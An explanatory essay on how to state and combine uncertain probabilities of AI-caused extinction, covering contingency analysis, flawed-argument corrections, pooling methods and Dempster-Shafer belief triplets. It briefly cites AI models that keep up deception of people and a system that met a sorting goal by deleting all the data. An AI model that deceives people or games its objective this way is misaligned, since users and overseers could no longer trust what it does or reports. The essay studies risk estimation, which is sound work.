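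Pearl agrees that people should distinguish sure from unsure probabilities, but he thinks ordinary probability theory already makes this distinction. Following the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, he looks for contingencies, uncertain conditions that would change the estimate. One of his examples is a football team whose chance of winning depends on whether its star player is suspended, whether the field is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. The chance ranges from 40 to 70 percent depending on the combination, with an average of 53 percent and a standard deviation of 7.8 points. If a fan learns that the star will play and that rain is likely, the average rises to about 56 percent and the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points.

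Clara's beliefs fit this pattern. Her 42 percent is the probability of extinction if AI is hard to align, and "AI is hard to align" is an ordinary claim about the world. Her confidence then depends on how much her estimate would change if she learned which contingencies were true.

This is close to Friedman and Zeckhauser's responsiveness, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone can learn more. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of stomach cancer and refuses to answer any questions. The doctor's estimate won't change because she can't learn anything more, but Pearl points out that this gives her no extra confidence in it. Her confidence should depend on how varied the possible explanations of the patient's condition are, whether or not she will ever find out which is true. By this standard, p(doom) can deserve low confidence even though participants in the adversarial collaboration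 expected to change their estimates very little by 2030, because they may have expected to learn little about the questions that matter most.

The measure depends on which contingencies an analyst includes. If she included the exact motion of the hand that tosses a coin, her probability of heads would swing between 0 and 100 percent, and she would have no confidence in "50 percent". Pearl leaves out details too fine for anyone to observe in normal life, as well as consequences of the event, such as a bell that rings only if the coin lands heads. These rules work well for coins, but there is no agreed level of detail for extinction. If Clara added government cooperation to her list of contingencies, her spread could grow but not shrink. She should therefore say which contingencies she used.

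### The chance that an argument is wrong

An analyst can't list every way in which she might be mistaken, but she can allow for the chance that her whole argument is unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A is the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. A risk report gives only P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true, because it can't fully account for mistakes in its own argument.

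Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Her overall probability of catastrophe should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

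One chance in a thousand is a generous assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model had left out a reaction that produced most of the energy.

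The main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. They relied on evidence from cosmic rays, which have long caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. Their argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

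The argument turned out to have a gap. When the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this effect, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The formula needs a separate estimate of P(X|not A) because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion.

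The chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed is usually the hardest probability to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Even then, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they knew of no argument for a figure that low.

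### Doubt about very low and very high estimates

The formula matters most for estimates near 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that p(doom) is 0.01 percent, and a pessimist has an argument that it is 99.9 percent. Each admits a 10 percent chance that their own argument is flawed, in which case they would put p(doom) at 10 percent.

Sceptic: (0.9 × 0.01%) + (0.1 × 10%) ≈ 1%

Pessimist: (0.9 × 99.9%) + (0.1 × 10%) ≈ 91%

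The sceptic's estimate rises a hundredfold. The pessimist's falls by only nine points, but that raises humanity's chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11. The same doubt would not have changed an estimate of 10 percent, because that equals the fallback. Other fallbacks would not move a 10 percent estimate far. It would rise to 14 percent with a fallback of 50 percent and fall to about 9 percent with a fallback of 1 percent.

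The sceptic could object that 10 percent is much too high a fallback, because a mistake in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. If her fallback is 0.1 percent, her estimate only doubles, to about 0.02 percent. The objection is fair, but she now needs a reason for the 0.1 percent that doesn't depend on the argument she is doubting.

She would do better with two independent arguments. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would decay, that any which didn't decay could not lose their electric charge in the way a disaster required, and that even if both claims were wrong, dense stars would not have survived this long if such black holes were dangerous. Similarly, a sceptic about AI might argue that killing everyone is extremely difficult and that the world changes slowly. If either reason were enough on its own, and each had an independent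 10 percent chance of being flawed, there would be only a 1 percent chance that both were. With the original fallback of 10 percent, her estimate would then be about 0.11 percent. But these two reasons could easily fail together, since an AI that sped up technological progress might also find new ways to kill people.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil, for example, won't destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This argument is less reassuring about AI, because researchers have proposed mechanisms by which AI could cause extinction, however uncertain they are.

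### Bates's analysis of uncertain premises

Carlsmith reached his estimate of about 5 percent by multiplying single figures for six premises. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates examines the effect of uncertainty in those figures. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence would escape control and cause a catastrophe, assuming that someone invented it. Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises for the survey and added one to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately order.

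Multiplying the average answers for the six premises gives 18.7 percent. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent. He converted each result to odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), took the geometric mean of the odds, or a close approximation to it, and converted that back to a probability. This gave about 1.6 percent, his best estimate of the risk.

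Many of the results are low because a high probability for one premise can't offset a low probability for another. Four premises at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth at 100 percent leaves the product unchanged.

But uncertainty about the premises doesn't make catastrophe less likely overall. Suppose an argument has two independent premises, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10 percent or 90 percent. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Three of them are below 10 percent, but their arithmetic mean is 25 percent, the same as if each premise had a probability of 50 percent. Taking the geometric mean of their odds instead gives a probability of 12.5 percent.

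Bates's results follow the same pattern. About 5 percent of them put the risk at 50 percent or more. If every result is equally likely to be right, those alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6 percent. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 results is 9.65 percent. (It is lower than 18.7 percent because he had also used geometric means to average the answers for each premise.)

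Bates acknowledges that the random sampling also treats each person's answers as independent, although someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to contain. If high answers tend to go together, the arithmetic mean should be higher than the simulated one. He also had only one model to work with, in which every premise must be true for a catastrophe to happen.

Bates wanted readers to put more weight on the spread than on 1.6 percent, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. But a result that combines one person's view of incentives with another's view of containment may not describe any possible world. Clara's two figures are easier to interpret, because each is conditional on a stated fact about how hard AI is to align.

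### Arithmetic means, geometric means and medians

Clara's estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to be right, have an arithmetic mean of 10 percent, a geometric mean of 4 percent and a median of 2 percent. Only the arithmetic mean is her probability of extinction. If 100 civilisations were in her position and 20 of them found AI hard to align, on average 8.4 of those 20 would die out, along with 1.6 of the other 80, for a total of 10.

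How to combine estimates from different people is less clear. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, defends the arithmetic mean here too, over the geometric mean of the odds (which is equivalent to averaging log odds). If one of several experts is right and nobody can tell which, the situation is just like Clara's. The geometric mean can also give incoherent answers. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50 percent to a different event and 25 percent to each of the other two. The geometric mean gives each event about 32.5 percent, so the total is about 97 percent when it should be 100.

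The geometric mean is also very sensitive to extremely low answers. If nine forecasters put p(doom) at 10 percent and a tenth puts it at one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean is 9 percent and the geometric mean is about 0.8 percent. Giving the tenth forecaster that much influence is sensible if they know something the others don't, but it is a serious mistake if they are just overconfident.

Readers replied to the post with counterexamples. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying. One reader also noted that on the forecasting website Metaculus, medians and geometric means have consistently beaten arithmetic means on yes-or-no questions. This is useful evidence about ordinary forecasts, but it comes from questions with known answers,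 and no such record exists for extinction.

Sometimes no average of experts' probabilities is right. If two experts start at 50 percent and independently find evidence that lowers each of them to 25 percent, someone who combines their evidence should go down to 10 percent. Similarly, Dietrich argues that when everyone in a group gives 70 percent, whether the group should give 70 percent or more depends on what information each member has. Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the arithmetic mean can be justified as a procedure but not as the best use of the group's knowledge. According to Baccelli and Stewart's *Support for Geometric Pooling*, even the geometric mean matches full Bayesian reasoning only under restrictive conditions.

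The choice therefore depends on the question and on where the estimates came from.

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How likely is the event if exactly one of several models is right? | Arithmetic mean, weighted by each model's chance of being right |
| What should a group forecast if its members share the same information but judge it differently? | Geometric mean of the odds |
| What does the middle member of the group think? | Median |
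| How likely is the event if each forecaster has separate evidence? | Combine the evidence instead of averaging |

This helps in choosing between the two averages of the adversarial collaboration's final medians. The choice depends on why an official thinks the two camps disagree. If she thinks that one camp is right but has no idea which, she should use the arithmetic mean, about 10 percent. If she thinks that both camps have judged the same evidence reasonably, she has a case for the geometric mean, 1.7 percent.

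## Belief and Plausibility as separate numbers

Clara could combine her two figures for p(doom) into one estimate because she had a view on how likely each was to be right. An analyst who knows too little to weight the possible figures could instead report the evidence for extinction and the evidence against it as separate numbers. In May 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a proposal for doing this, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026). Lohn argues that a single probability is much better suited to dice than to catastrophes that have never happened.

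### Randomness and ignorance

Lohn separates uncertainty that comes from randomness (aleatoric) from uncertainty that comes from ignorance (epistemic). With a die, the first is not knowing which face will come up, and the second is not knowing what is on the faces. One of his AI examples is a finding that models that deceive people keep up the deception about 85 percent of the time. That variation is random, but experts also don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond, which is ignorance. He expects ignorance to remain the larger source of uncertainty about AI for some time.

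His main example is a six-sided die. One face has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. Three questions about the next roll sound alike but have different answers.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a star? (probability) | 1/3 | one of the three visible faces has a star |
| How strong is the evidence for a star? (Belief) | 1/6 | only one of the six faces definitely has a star |
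| Could a star come up? (Plausibility) | 4/6 | only two of the six faces are definitely blank |

Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. Both terms come from evidence theory, or Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in 1967 and 1976. Its users now include people in risk analysis, medicine and defence, according to *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025).

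Someone who gives a star a probability of 1/3 must give a blank 2/3, because probabilities add up to one. Beliefs can add up to less than one. The Belief in a star is 1/6 and the Belief in a blank is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. Lohn also gives the example of a witness who is 80 percent reliable and accuses a man of murder. Her testimony justifies an 80 percent Belief in his guilt, but the other 20 percent is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still be right.

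### The triplet

For AI, Lohn proposes three numbers that add up to one: certainty in catastrophe (C), certainty in no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). He writes them as [C, N, I], so the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is 1 − N, which is the same as C + I. To get a probability, he ignores I and divides:

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

People who assign catastrophe the same probability can have very different triplets. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] thinks she knows everything relevant and puts the probability at 25 percent. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way, but the little he has is three to one against catastrophe, so his probability is also 25 percent. Catastrophe has a Plausibility of 25 percent for her and 99.7 percent for him.

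Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration, in which the sceptics' first median was 0.1 percent and the concerned group's was 25 percent. The sceptics' figure could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent, and would disagree only about how strong the case against it is.

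This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the participants for triplets. Lohn thinks it more likely that the groups' Beliefs differed, because the concerned participants had an argument for catastrophe and the sceptics had one against it.

### Whether a triplet implies a probability

The conversion formula assumes that what people don't know resembles what they do know. This is reasonable for the die if the three visible faces are a random sample of the six. But [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is like having seen only four faces of a thousand-sided die, one with a star and three blank. That is a very small sample, and the evidence about AI isn't a random sample.

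The answer is very different if people treat possibilities they know nothing about as equally likely. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) traces this assumption, called the Principle of Insufficient Reason, to Laplace. Half of the ignorance would then go to catastrophe and half to no catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe would be C + I/2.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C ÷ (C + N) | C + I/2 |
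|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25.05% |
| Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% | 49.95% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

Splitting the ignorance equally doubles the second expert's probability and shrinks the gap between the two groups from 250-fold to twofold. Equal splitting is also the wrong method, since it would give every poorly understood disaster a probability near 50 percent. Choosing between the two formulas requires an assumption about things nobody knows, and for AI that assumption can affect the result more than all the evidence in the triplet.

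Lohn's formula also fails when the evidence is one-sided. The last triplet in the table has modest evidence for catastrophe and none against it, and the formula converts this to a 100 percent probability of catastrophe. Lohn suggests that triplet for experts who say "probability" when they mean Belief, so he would not convert it himself. Even with some evidence on each side, small changes in the inputs can change the result greatly when ignorance is high. If the second expert raised C from 0.001 to 0.003, his probability would rise from 25 to 50 percent, and nobody can measure the weight of evidence that finely.

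### Combining two experts

Lohn also means his triplets to be used for combining several people's views. He imagines two experts, A and B, who are 15 and 20 percent confident in catastrophe, and an analyst who has to decide what the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean.

Suppose first that the analyst treats all of it as evidence against catastrophe. The triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and she multiplies each part of one by each part of the other:

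- agreement on catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- agreement on no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining values by 1 − 0.29, so the total is one again. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule, which Ron Yager proposed in 1987, counts the conflict as ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

If the analyst treats the remainder as ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. When one expert has evidence for catastrophe and the other is ignorant, nothing contradicts the evidence, so it counts in full. The combined Belief is (0.15 × 0.2) + (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.32.

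Lohn's intermediate case starts from the first pair of triplets but assumes each expert is only 30 percent reliable. The analyst multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the other 0.7 to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Lohn's appendix contains a few slips, such as 0.003 for 0.03, but recalculation confirms the results in his main text.

| Reading of the remainder | Rule | Combined triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
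|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | either | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | 32% | 100% |
| All evidence against | Dempster's | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All evidence against | Yager's | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] | 3% | 32% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster's | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | 7.8% | 58% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Yager's | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] | 7.6% | 59% |

The choice of rule hardly matters in the last two rows, because the experts admit so much ignorance that they rarely contradict each other. How the analyst interprets the remainder matters far more, and the effect grows with the number of experts. When ten experts each say "10 percent", Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about one in 3.5 billion if she treats the other 90 percent as evidence against catastrophe, and 65 percent if she treats it as ignorance.

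Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. People who write about AI risk mostly read the same papers, so counting each person's view as new evidence would be a mistake. For experts who judge the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is related to the geometric mean. For the experts who are 30 percent reliable, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their two triplets.

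Even with independent evidence, the 4.2 percent needs an explanation, because it is lower than either expert's figure. Lohn points out that Bayes' theorem gives the same number, and that two independent reasons to expect no catastrophe should lower the odds. But Bayes' theorem gives 4.2 percent only if both experts started at 50 percent. If both had started at 1 percent, their figures of 15 and 20 percent would be two independent reasons to expect catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would combine them into 81 percent. The triplets don't include a starting point, so the analyst can't tell from them which calculation is right.

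### Zadeh's paradox

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a case in which Dempster's rule gives an absurd answer. In Sentz and Ferson's retelling, one doctor thinks a patient has a 99 percent chance of meningitis and a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. Another thinks the patient has a 99 percent chance of concussion and a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so after Dempster's rule discards the conflict, the Belief in a tumour is 100 percent. Yager's rule gives it 0.01 percent and assigns the rest to ignorance.

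The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose one expert gives 99 percent to extinction and 1 percent to permanent disempowerment, while another gives 99 percent to a good outcome and 1 percent to permanent disempowerment. Combining their estimates with Dempster's rule would make disempowerment certain.

The problem is less obvious with only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, but it remains. If Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent becomes [0.999, 0.001, 0] and Yann LeCun's estimate, taken as 0.01 percent, becomes [0.0001, 0.9999, 0], Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of about 9 percent, with no ignorance. A reader would see a precise and apparently well-founded number, even though it came from two people who contradict each other almost completely. Under Yager's rule the Belief is 0.01 percent and the Plausibility is 99.9 percent, and this wide gap at least shows that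 the two estimates leave the question unresolved.

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. *Zadeh Example*, a documentation page for the R package dst, credits R. Haenni with showing in 2005 that the surprising result comes mostly from how people model the case. The doctors' numbers allow no chance that either doctor is wrong. If each has a 1 percent chance of being unreliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 49 percent each and the tumour 1.5 percent.

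*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects this defence, arguing that discounting the sources doesn't repair the rule when conflict remains high and that no theory shows in advance when to trust the result. A small discount does give a sensible result in the doctors' case. But someone has to choose the discount, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions that could show how reliable they are, as past diagnoses can for a doctor.

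A stricter response is to refuse to combine some sources. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, allow two sources to be combined only if there could be a set of cases in which they never contradict each other. Lohn's experts fail this test when they admit no ignorance, because if A expects catastrophe in 15 of 100 possible worlds and B in 20, they must contradict each other in at least five. They pass when they are only 30 percent reliable, because each then leaves 70 worlds undecided. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replies that the restriction depends on Zadeh's model of the theory and does not apply in another model.

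### Pearl's criticism

Judea Pearl's *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990) raises a more basic objection, about what Belief means. Pearl interprets Belief as the probability that the available evidence proves a claim, but people making decisions usually want the probability that the claim is true. An engineer deciding whether to replace a part in a circuit, for example, needs the probability that the part is faulty, which can be much higher than the probability that she can prove it faulty.

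Pearl illustrates the difference between Belief and probability with a sandwich. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a coin to decide his guess. Paul has a 50 percent chance of winning, but his Belief in winning is zero, because neither result of the toss would prove that he has won. Learning that the sandwich was ham would raise his Belief to 50 percent, and so would learning that it was turkey. Someone who acted on Belief would therefore pay to find out what was in the sandwich, although the answer could not change the chance of winning.

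The gap between Belief and Plausibility can also mislead, and Pearl concludes from a well-known puzzle that it doesn't measure ignorance. One of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. A jailer who knows the answer names prisoner 2 as innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could be anything from 0 to 50 percent, depending on how the jailer chooses. Dempster's rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at exactly 50 percent, which leaves no gap even though nobody has learned anything about how he chooses.

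Lohn explains the gap between Belief and Plausibility as the effect of ignorance. His explanation is correct for a single triplet just given by an expert, but it can fail once an analyst combines evidence. For similar reasons, he warns against always treating Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest possible probabilities. *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory* (Brodzik and Enders, 2011) supports this warning with a case in which Dempster's rule and ordinary probability theory give different answers.

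Lohn cites Pearl as a frequent critic who nevertheless agrees that these methods offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in his next sentence, Pearl objects that the available methods for turning such evidence into decisions can't use that richness.

Pearl does see one good use for them. When someone says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20 percent sure", she expects her listeners to become more convinced, even if they started at 50 percent. Her 20 percent is an instruction about how far to revise an estimate. Pearl turns such a statement into a likelihood ratio, the number by which listeners should multiply their odds. For a triplet, it is the Plausibility of catastrophe divided by the Plausibility of no catastrophe:

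likelihood ratio = (C + I) ÷ (N + I)

For [0.25, 0.75, 0] the ratio is one third, so a listener at 50 percent should go down to 25 percent and a listener at 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] it is 0.998, so both listeners should barely move. A ratio this close to 1 describes an expert who knows almost nothing far better than a probability of 25 percent does. The difference between Belief and probability also matters when someone gives a p(doom) of 10 percent but means Belief. With no evidence against catastrophe, the ratio is only 1.11, which would move a listener from 1 percent to 1.1 percent.

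### Lohn's own reservations

Lohn says that rival rules can give "strange and varied outcomes", which he calls an important shortcoming, and he does not think any of them is always best. He also admits that expert judgments of Belief and Plausibility might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. But the judgments might be more accurate if it is easier to tell whether an expert is reliable than whether her claim is true, as can happen with witnesses. Neither possibility has been tested against AI catastrophes on this scale, because there have been none.

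Lohn's main reason for the proposal is to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk, not to make estimates more accurate. Researchers could already test whether it helps by giving officials the same judgment in different formats, but the brief reports no such test. Officials might misread the new format, since Irwin and Mandel found that readers treat even ordinary confidence levels partly as probabilities. "Extinction is 99.7 percent plausible" sounds like a prediction of extinction, but the same triplet makes human survival 99.9 percent plausible. Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policy, but an official alarmed by such a number may have misunderstood it.

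### Triplets, confidence ratings and intervals

A triplet can partly serve as a confidence rating. Two sceptics might both put p(doom) at 0.5 percent, one with [0.0045, 0.8955, 0.1] and the other with [0.0005, 0.0995, 0.9]. An intelligence report might give the first estimate high confidence and the second low confidence. The triplets also show that the first sceptic has a strong case against catastrophe, while the second has little evidence of any kind.

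But ignorance corresponds to only one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three components, the reliability of the evidence. It doesn't show whether the second sceptic could learn more by next year. Combining triplets can also mix the components. Under Yager's rule, two experts who each reported zero ignorance had a combined ignorance of 29 percent, all of it from their disagreement. A reader who saw only the result couldn't tell whether evidence was missing or the experts disagreed. A rating of "low" with two sentences of reasons would make that clear.

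The other alternative is a probability interval, such as "between 2 and 42 percent". Sentz and Ferson give an example in which a single number would overstate what an expert knows. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that component A caused a system to fail. If A didn't cause the failure, B or C did, but she knows nothing about either. Splitting the remaining 70 percent equally would give B a precise 35 percent based on no knowledge of B. She can only support a range of 0 to 70 percent for B.

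When there are only two outcomes, an interval can contain the same information as a triplet. Clara thought the right figure for p(doom) was either 2 or 42 percent. If Belief is the lower limit and Plausibility the upper one, her triplet is [0.02, 0.58, 0.4]. But neither the interval nor the triplet includes her view that 2 percent is four times as likely to be right as 42 percent. Lohn's formula would convert her triplet to 3.3 percent, and equal splitting would convert it to 22 percent, but her own estimate is 10 percent.

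With three or more outcomes, intervals can express some things that Belief and Plausibility can't. Suppose an analyst is sure only that extinction, permanent disempowerment and a good outcome each have a probability of at most 50 percent. As Pearl shows for any three such events, no assignment of evidence fits these limits. Limiting extinction to 50 percent would require half of all the evidence to support "one of the other two". The other two limits would each require another half, for a total of 150 percent.

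An interval is also easier to explain, because it uses only probabilities. Its main weakness is that readers don't know what its ends mean. They could be the lowest and highest figures the analyst finds defensible, or leave out a few extreme possibilities. Hinton's "10 to 20 percent" has this problem. An analyst can avoid it by explaining the ends and adding a best estimate: "My estimate is 10 percent, and I could not rule out any figure from 2 to 42 percent."

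### Two more questions for experts

Lohn's practical recommendation doesn't depend on the disputed mathematics. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He offers other versions of these questions that begin "How certain are you", but they are riskier because an expert could easily just repeat her probability.

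The answers would show what an estimate is based on. If the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had claimed strong evidence against catastrophe, the organisers could have asked to see it. If they had claimed only weak evidence on both sides, their 0.1 percent would have rested mostly on a starting assumption that catastrophes are rare, and the two groups could have debated whether that assumption suits AI. The concerned group would have had to say how much of their 25 percent came from evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe and how much from the lack of a good argument that it would not.

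It would be better to collect these answers in words than to put them straight into a formula. "Strength of evidence" has no unit, so one expert's 0.3 might be another's 0.05. If an official took Pearl's definition literally and asked how likely it is that present evidence proves extinction will happen, even a very worried expert might answer "close to zero". Her answer would be more useful if she named her best evidence on each side and said what is missing.

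## Whether policymakers should be given low-confidence probabilities

Lohn wants officials to keep asking experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Other researchers think these probabilities should have no place in policy. A detailed case for this view comes from two computer scientists at Princeton University, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Their argument has five premises:

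1. A forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgment.
2. For extinction from AI, there are no past cases to count and no theory to calculate from.
3. That leaves personal judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ by orders of magnitude.
4. Nobody can tell which forecasters to trust, because skill at forecasting rare events is impossible to check.
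5. A government that imposes costly restrictions owes the public reasons that people can assess, and an unexplained number isn't a reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, or to companies and academics using them. They apply Friedman and Zeckhauser's three components of confidence and find that AI extinction forecasts do badly on the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. So they would agree that a p(doom) of 10 percent deserves low confidence, and the dispute is about what an official should do with such a number.

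### Past cases and theories

Narayanan and Kapoor think the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. A car insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20 percent with a different set of past accidents, which is tolerable. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. No country had left the euro before 2015, so a forecaster asked whether Greece would leave could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. The choice is harder still for extinction from AI. People have proposed animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

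The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that forecasters can find past cases for each part of the scenario. They can use AI's record in chess, Go and standardised tests to judge whether it will surpass people in general. Some systems have already pursued the wrong goals, such as one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it all, and forecasters can use these to judge whether future AI will too. They can estimate the fate of a displaced species from what humans have done to other species, which now go extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. They then multiply the probabilities of the parts.

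This works fairly well for the first two parts. It works better now than in 2024 because there are more cases of AI surpassing people and of AI misbehaving. It works badly for the last part because a higher extinction rate across all species doesn't show how likely a numerous and widespread species is to die out, or whether AI would treat humans as humans have treated other animals. Since the parts are multiplied together, one poorly supported part makes the whole estimate unreliable.

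A good theory could make up for the lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but the comparison is shaky and doesn't address loss of control.

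Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, sees structural obstacles to any estimate of p(doom). He examines a model in which humanity has several layers of protection. A simple case shows how such a model can mislead someone with no evidence. Suppose there are four layers, any one of which would save humanity. That person might assume each layer is independently as likely to fail as to hold, which makes the chance of doom 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. But that person could also treat five outcomes as equally likely, in which the first, second, third or fourth layer saves humanity or none does, and the chance of doom would be 20 percent.

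### Personal judgment

The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament varied even more than their medians did. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters were at or below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation but no quantitative models. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

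Defenders of forecasting reply that officials can't avoid judging unprecedented events. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, so there is no good base rate for nuclear escalation, but governments still have to decide how much of that risk to accept. Mistakes are also easier to find in a numerical estimate than in a phrase like "extremely unlikely". Suppose an adviser puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but says that a huge cyberattack by AI would raise her estimate to one in a thousand and that such an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening. That possibility alone contributes one in 100,000 to the risk, ten times her whole estimate, so at least one of her numbers is wrong.

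Kent argued for numbers because words hide disagreement, as "a serious possibility" did in 1951. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers do better. Experts were bewildered when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts are putting precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and that officials then interpret those numbers as vaguely as before.

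But the example supports Kent. Because Khan gave a number, everyone could see that her optimism included a 15 percent chance of doom. If she had only called herself an optimist, many people would have misunderstood her without realizing it. Narayanan and Kapoor also needed a number to explain what they meant by "optimistic". They say 15 percent is about a thousand times too high, which implies a limit of about 0.015 percent.

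However, an adviser who gives a probability is only stating what she believes, and she may have no good grounds for it. Kent reserved "possible" for important matters on which analysts could not give odds, so his argument for using numbers doesn't require one for every question.

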